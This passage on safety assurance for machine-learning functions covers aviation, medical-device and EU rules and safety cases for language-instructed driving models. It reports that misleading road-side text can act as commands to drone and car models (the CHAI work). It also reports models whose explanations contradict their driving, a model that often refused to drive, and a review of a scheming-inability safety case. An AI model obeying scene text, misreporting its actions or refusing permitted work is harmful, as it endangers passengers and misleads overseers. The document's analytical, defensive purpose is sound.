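Aviation limits how often a failure may occur, whatever technology a system uses, but it has no agreed way to show that a learned function meets those limits.

EASA asks for "learning assurance", a planned set of activities meant to find and correct errors in the data and the training. The developer must also show that the model generalises and withstands disturbances. The developer first defines the requirements and the operational design domain, then prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it. The developer then verifies the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, because converting a model can change its behaviour.

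EASA sorts applications into levels by how the system and its users share the work. The sign detector is level 1 because it assists the crew. Automatic braking under the pilots' supervision would be level 2, and taxiing with little or no human intervention would be level 3.

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU AI Act. It intends to extend the framework later to parts of aviation that the Act does not single out. On 3 June 2026, it released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, the guidance that describes learning assurance. Neither document is binding. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) still described the specifications as a proposal and the new issue as a step towards future rules.

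The same paper suggests questions that an aviation authority can put to an applicant, and they come close to the four questions:

- What are the limits of the intended domain, and what should nobody use the system for?
- How did the developer select and label the data, and are they representative?
- How did the developer verify that the model generalises and is robust?
- After release, how will the operator detect data drift, cyber threats and worsening performance?

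EASA also asks whether the role expected of people is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. For the sign detector, this question arises in rain at night, when the pilots may not see the sign either.

The industry standard that should supply more detail is still unpublished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are preparing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025 the committee still hoped to publish in June 2026, after a first ballot that produced about 1,800 comments (SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025)). In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

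The draft's first issue covers only supervised learning in models that stop learning before release. It excludes information security and human factors, and covers nothing above assurance level C. The sign detector, at level D, would qualify, but the version that supports fully autonomous taxiing, at level B or A, would not. The committee chose the level C limit to keep a new technology away from the most severe failures, but this means the first issue will not help with the functions that most need a strong argument.

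SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance against thresholds, which is consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its thresholds. A sign detector that misses 8% of images is then correct if its threshold allows that many misses. The thresholds come from the system's requirements, so an error in those requirements carries over to the qualified model.

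### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve many medical devices before anyone can sell them. Its guidance on AI is advisory. The main document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, came out as a draft in January 2025. A final version would not be binding either.

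Under the draft, manufacturers should describe the intended use, patients and clinical setting, and show that the data represent those patients. They should test on data independent of the development data, and report results with confidence intervals and separate figures for relevant patient groups. The draft also covers monitoring after release and security threats such as data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead the model.

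The draft sets no minimum accuracy, because the acceptable error rate depends on what the device is for. Missing a cancer, for example, is riskier than mislabelling a harmless spot. FDA does not generally ask for a safety case for AI software, although it has recommended one for infusion pumps since 2014.

US law is most specific about updates. Since the end of 2022, a manufacturer has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without a new submission. FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

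1. a description of each intended change;
2. a protocol for the data, retraining, testing and release, with acceptance criteria;
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

Aviation has no such scheme for the sign detector, but a similar plan might allow retraining on images from new airports with the same camera. The protocol could require 15,000 unseen approaches without a miss, and no increase in the miss rate on wet nights. The manufacturer has to set these criteria before seeing the new model's results. A new camera would fall outside the plan and need fresh approval. Monitoring still has to continue after each change, because the plan can't include tests for failures nobody has thought of.

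In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested a different approach for cars, in which authorities would audit the manufacturer's system for managing data, models and changes and would not need to re-approve each model update. This would be quicker than agreeing on every type of change, but it assumes that a good process produces a good model, and each retrained model would still need its own tests.

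### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the places and circumstances of use, so a developer would have to justify using German images for a car driven on British roads. The article does not set a maximum share of wrong labels, so the developer still has to work out whether the labels are accurate enough for the claimed error rate.

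Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The article names data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that security measures must address where relevant. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and European standards bodies are working on technical standards that will give the details.

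As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these articles directly to products such as medical devices and machinery if the AI is the product or a safety component of it and the product needs an outside assessment. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from this group, so their manufacturers should check the current list. Cars and aircraft are already outside the group, but the Act obliges EU lawmakers to take the same requirements into account when they write vehicle and aviation rules, which is why EASA drafted its specifications.

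An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### The four questions side by side

In the table, "none" means the text sets no numerical limit on how often the function may fail. The developer then has to derive one from the hazard, as Pai does for the sign detector.

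| Text and status | Is the requirement well defined? | Do the data stand for the intended function? | Are adversarial examples dealt with? | Does operation match training? | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 (advises) | Derive it from the vehicle's safety requirements | Data requirements and a safety analysis of the data | No clause of its own | Field data, re-evaluation and retraining | None |
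| ISO 21448:2022 (advises) | Developer justifies an acceptance criterion | Brief treatment in an annex | Deliberate attacks excluded | Monitoring for new hazardous scenarios | None |
| UL 4600, third edition (advises) | Safety case must justify it | Safety case must argue it | Through a security plan | Safety performance indicators | None |
| UN Regulation 185 (binds where applied, from January 2027 at the earliest) | At least as good as a competent and careful driver | Left to the safety case | Under general cybersecurity | Monitoring and reporting | None |
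| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 (binds) | Manufacturer justifies an acceptance criterion | Left to the manufacturer | Under general cybersecurity | Reporting in service | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, as an indication |
| EASA's AI specifications and concept paper (proposals) | Intended function and limits of the domain | Selection, labelling and representativeness | Robustness and cyber threats | Drift and worsening performance | None for the model; general aviation rules limit system failures |
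| ED-324/ARP6983 (unpublished draft) | Derived from the system's requirements | Data quality requirements | Information security excluded | No learning after release | None for the model; set for each system |
| FDA guidance (advises; the law on change plans binds) | Intended use, patients and setting | Representative data and independent tests | Poisoning and misleading inputs | Monitoring and agreed changes | None |
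| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 (binds; in regulated products from August 2028) | "Appropriate" accuracy, declared to users | Relevant, representative, as free of errors as possible | Named explicitly | Consistent performance throughout the system's life | None |

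## Functions built on large pretrained models

The developer of the sign detector chooses its training images, and the network can only report signs. Many developers now start instead from a large pretrained model that another organisation has trained on huge collections of images and text, then adapt it with a smaller data set of their own. A vision-language model gives text answers to questions about images. A vision-language-action model also outputs movement commands, so it can drive a car directly from camera images and a passenger's instructions.

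Paterson and colleagues note that AMLAS is mainly for traditional components, such as image classifiers, rather than generative models like large language models. Its six stages can still organise the work, but each of the four questions becomes harder to answer.

The driving model SimLingo shows why. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted it from InternVL2-1B, a small vision-language model. It receives a camera image, the car's speed, directions and a text prompt. It writes a sentence about what the car should do and why, then outputs the positions the car should reach every quarter of a second and the path it should follow. Conventional controllers turn these into steering, acceleration and braking. SimLingo has driven only in CARLA, a simulator.

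### Requirements written partly in prose

A natural requirement is that such a car reject dangerous instructions, but whether an instruction is dangerous usually depends on the situation. In a demonstration in *SafeDriveVLA* (2026), a model receives an instruction to turn left at 8 m/s without stopping. It complies for three frames, but in the fourth that speed would cause a collision with a vehicle ahead, so the model goes straight on instead.

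Testers can check the requirement more easily if it describes the car's movement: the car must stay within the speed limit and at least one second behind the vehicle in front, whatever the passenger asks.

The written output needs a separate requirement, because a model can describe one action and perform another. Renz and colleagues give the example of a model whose text reports a red light while its plan is to accelerate. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla around a course marked with cones. On one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol's explanation described the car as centred in a safe corridor, but the model then drove it over the line of cones. A safety case cannot cite a model's explanations as evidence of what the car will do unless tests show that the explanations match the car's actions.

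The specification also includes the prompt. In SimLingo, a flag in the prompt turns on a "dreaming" mode, in which the model plans whatever the instruction describes, even a crash. The car does not carry out this plan; researchers only check whether it matches the instruction. With the flag off, SimLingo must reject unsafe instructions. Because the flag reverses this requirement, the safety case needs evidence that nothing can turn it on while the car is moving.

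### Unknown pretraining data

Renz and colleagues collected 3.1 million driving samples at four a second, or about 215 hours. A reviewer can check these samples against the same four data properties as any other training set, but nobody can check the pretraining data this way without knowing what they contain. The adapted model may still depend heavily on the pretraining data. When Renz and colleagues trained the image encoder of a smaller version from scratch, the model's score on CARLA's public leaderboard fell from 6.87 to 0.45 out of 100. Longer training might have recovered some of the loss, but they doubt it would have recovered all of it.

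Adaptation does not erase what the model learned before. Renz and colleagues adapted SimLingo's language model by leaving its original weights unchanged and training small additions to them. A shortcut learned in pretraining, such as associating a kind of building with a kind of sign, could survive adaptation and affect the model's output only in a scene that the adaptation data lack. General knowledge from pretraining does not reliably fill gaps in the adaptation data. For example, SimLingo could not follow the instruction "Do a U-Turn", which its driving data did not cover.

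The argument about training data can therefore cover only the adaptation data, and it can't show that the model learned nothing harmful in pretraining. The safety case has to rely more on testing, so the test data must be new to the model.

### Test items the model has already met

Test contamination occurs when the pretraining data include items from the test. Suppose a share $c$ of the test images was in the pretraining data and the model gets all of those right. If its miss rate on new images is $r$, the measured miss rate is

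$$m = (1-c)\,r$$

A sign detector that misses 14% of new images would have a measured miss rate of 9.8%, within a limit of 10%, if 30% of the test images were in its training data and it missed none of those. This overlap, called contamination, can be in the text or in the images. According to research summarised in *MMBench-Live* (2026), even limited contamination can raise scores considerably, and the effect is greater for larger models.

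Contamination is difficult to detect from outside. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, deliberately trained open models on test items and found that existing detection methods failed or gave inconsistent results. Their method alters the meaning of the test items in a controlled way, and the contaminated models did worse on the altered versions. But to treat such a drop as evidence of contamination, a developer also needs to know that an uncontaminated model would cope with the same changes.

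*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports an audit of 12 pairs of models and benchmarks. One test looked for signs that a model recognised the published order of the items. It flagged two pairs, but further checks weakened both results. For one pair, a different model showed the same pattern, which disappeared when the auditors reordered the items. The pattern probably arose because the benchmark grouped its questions by microscope slide.

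A simpler check is to remove the images and see whether the model can still answer. *PISA-Bench* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply and concludes that the models had not trained on its questions. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that had memorised each image together with its answer would also do badly without the image.

Dates give better evidence that the test data was not in the model's training data. If the developer saves a copy of the pretrained model in March and records the test approaches in April, that copy cannot have been trained on those recordings. The developer must also keep them out of the adaptation data and, if the model runs on another company's servers, make sure that company does not train on them. A public benchmark may still help to choose between models, but the evidence for the failure rate should come from new private recordings.

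Ordinary leakage is also possible. SimLingo completed 67% of the routes in the Bench2Drive benchmark without an infraction. Those routes run through CARLA's Towns 1 to 15, and SimLingo's driving data came from Towns 1 to 10, 12 and 13, so the 67% mostly reflects performance in towns it was trained on.

### Text in the scene that acts as an instruction

An adversarial example changes what an ordinary sign detector detects. When a model follows language instructions, text in the scene can also change the task it carries out. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed in *CHAI* that misleading signs can act as commands to models that control drones and cars, and tested the attack on a real robotic vehicle.

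Such an attack is possible because the passenger's words and the camera image go into the same language model. SimLingo, for example, combines them into a single sequence. Robustness certificates do not help, because a sign with readable words changes the image far more than the certificates cover. Burbano and colleagues also call for defences that go beyond traditional adversarial robustness.

The car cannot ignore all text, because it must obey stop signs. A usable claim has to separate road signs from other text, for instance: "Apart from the road signs on the approved list, text in the scene never changes the car's destination or raises its speed." The developer can enforce part of this claim outside the model by accepting a new destination only from the passenger's screen. Testers still need to check that other text doesn't raise the car's speed, and a clean result covers only the texts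 they tried.

### An operational profile that includes what people ask

The operational profile now has to describe combinations of scenes and requests. "Overtake now" may be harmless on an empty dual carriageway and deadly before a bend. People also say things that no engineer would list. When Renz and colleagues told SimLingo "I really like my dog", it still chose a valid path. When they told it to turn right at a junction with no road to the right, its plan wavered, but the car went straight on and stayed on the road. These examples are encouraging, but they don't give a failure rate.

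The team can use logs from a trial to estimate how incomplete its list of requests is. If 1,200 of 10,000 logged requests occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate is that 12% of future requests will be new. Many of these will be new wordings of familiar requests, so the team should group the logged requests by meaning and repeat the calculation. The estimate also soon goes out of date, because passengers learn what the car will do and change what they ask for.

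### Safety-case patterns for instructed driving

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, offer reusable arguments for cars that take instructions. They started with the hazard analysis that car makers already use and applied it to SimLingo in four steps:

1. List what the system should do. They chose five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions.
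2. List nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.
3. Work out what happens if a function fails in each situation, rate the risk, and set a safety goal for the most serious cases.
4. Add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction.

They then compared the results with scenarios from LMDrive, another driving model, and wrote two patterns in GSN. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, the other that it accepts safe ones, and both split the claim by driving situation. In the SimLingo case, the patterns support two sub-claims under the top claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.

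Stating both claims is useful because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. But the safe events have no risk ratings, and one reason Yu and colleagues give for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points in the simulator. A better reason is that refusing a safe instruction can also kill someone. For example, a passenger who shouts "stop" may have seen a cyclist whom the camera missed.

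The larger weakness is the evidence, because Yu and colleagues describe no test of whether SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions. Their procedure requires the author to find a suitable item in the system's documents for each lowest-level claim, but has no step for claims that the documents do not support. The original SimLingo paper gives no refusal rate either. It reports that SimLingo followed 73% of instructions, but this was in dreaming mode, where driving towards an obstacle on request counts as a success. The nine situations also include U-turns, which SimLingo could not perform on request.

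*Language2Drive* (2026) reports a direct test with six unsafe requests, such as to tailgate, speed or park in an occupied bay. LMDrive's driving counted as safe in five of the six cases. SimLingo's counted as safe in none, although it never did what was forbidden. Six cases are far too few to support a safety claim, but they can be evidence against one. If SimLingo responded safely to 95% of such requests and the cases were independent, the chance of six failures would be about one in 64 million. The test includes no matching harmless requests, so it cannot show whether a model refuses too much.

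The patterns are therefore a reasonable list of claims to investigate. The case applies only to the simulator, and Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial language to future work.

### Replacing a missing specification

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems in general, including those that do not control a vehicle. It reviews 112 studies and finds that many safety arguments compare a system with a baseline without stating how safe the baseline is. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in use. It proposes keeping claims, arguments and evidence, but replacing the missing specification with statements that a reviewer can check.

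| What is missing | What the safety case states instead |
|---|---|
| A full description of correct behaviour | The task, the context and the controls under which the claim holds, including what the system cannot do |
| A known right answer | A comparator, such as the existing human process, and the largest acceptable difference |
| A complete list of hazards before release | Each hazard found in testing, its likely cause, the fix and the result of a retest |
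| A system that stays the same | The version, the indicators to watch and the changes that require new evidence |
| A single pass mark | Several thresholds and a rule for combining them, fixed in advance |

The comparator is the most useful of these and the easiest to misuse, as Lee and colleagues' own case study shows. In a pilot, GPT-4o replaced one of the two human reviewers in a government process for scoring tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, the two humans were inconsistent in 3.0% of cases, and the human and the model in 2.8%. The acceptance threshold was 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model can safely take over part of the work.

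The sample is too small to support that. If each tender counts once, 2.8% is five or six disagreements, and the exact upper 95% limit is between 5.2% and 5.8%, which is above the threshold. The two processes differ by less than half a tender. Agreement is also a poor measure of correctness, since a model that shared the human reviewer's bias towards large suppliers would agree with the reviewer more often. The claim covers safety, fairness and reliability, but the only figures given are for consistency.

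### Narrowing the function

One response is to restrict the function enough that the developer can answer the four questions. For example, the sign detector can be built from a pretrained image model if its only outputs are "sign" and "no sign". The requirement and the test of whole approaches do not change, new recordings rule out test contamination, and the developer has no requests to predict. A clean, representative test then supports the claim whatever the pretraining data contained.

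For driving, the best argument for narrowing comes from SimLingo. The smaller version without language ability completed 66.8% of the Bench2Drive routes, compared with 67.3% for the full model, so language ability barely improved the driving. A short list of fixed commands is a possible compromise. SimLingo completed 65.8% of the routes when given simple commands such as "turn right" instead of GPS positions, a difference within the variation between training runs. If a developer tested 12 commands 3,000 times each and saw no dangerous responses in the 36,000 trials, the results would support a limit of about one dangerous response in 1,000 for each command.

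Narrowing the function gives up some of the flexibility that made the large model attractive. A passenger could no longer tell the car to "pull in behind the blue van", and the car might lose general knowledge that would have helped in a situation nobody listed. Narrowing also does not remove the pretraining, since even the smaller SimLingo relied on a pretrained image encoder.

### Limiting the system around the model

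The other response is to accept that nobody can specify the model fully, and argue for safety from limits on the system, monitoring and staged release. The strongest argument for this approach is that engineers can often specify what must never happen even when they cannot specify everything the model should do. For example, a separate controller could check each planned path against radar readings and the speed limit, and brake if the path is unsafe, whether the cause is a careless passenger, an adversarial sign or a flaw from pretraining.

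Such a controller is also easier to test than the model, because engineers can feed it dangerous paths instead of waiting for the model to produce them. If it stops all 300 test paths, they can be 95% confident that it would miss at most 1% of dangerous paths, provided that the artificial paths resemble the model's real mistakes. However, the controller can't stop a path if it can't sense the danger, and it may block an unusual but correct manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass an accident.

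Staged release guards against whatever the controller misses, but the evidence from each stage limits the size of the next. Suppose the cars have driven 100,000 km with safety drivers and had no dangerous responses. The upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is then about three dangerous responses per 100,000 km. If the developer will risk at most three in the next stage, that stage can cover only another 100,000 km. The total distance doubles with each stage, so reaching 100 million km takes ten more stages.

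A new model version can force the developer to start over. During the development of *DrivingBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol drove consistently, while GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive with the same prompts and tools. A developer who relies on another company's model must therefore either have a contract that fixes the version or repeat the tests whenever the version changes.

Arguments about whole systems are also easy to leave vague. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers, who spent about four person-months on the review, praised the argument's clear structure but found that it did not define severe harm, specify whether the system included tools and guardrails, or state how long the argument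 would remain valid. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the argument to decide on deployment or meant it only as research.

They also found counterexamples to a central premise, that severe harm would require exceptional stealth. In one, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024 without any concealment.

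For a car, the developer should narrow the function first and use system limits for the remaining risk, because a fixed list of commands makes the model and the controller easier to test. System limits are weaker where the output is advice. An engineer can specify a braking distance, but no simple controller can tell when a plausible drug dose is wrong for a particular patient. A function that gives such advice needs either a narrow task whose answers experts can check, or a clinician with the time and information to reject wrong advice.
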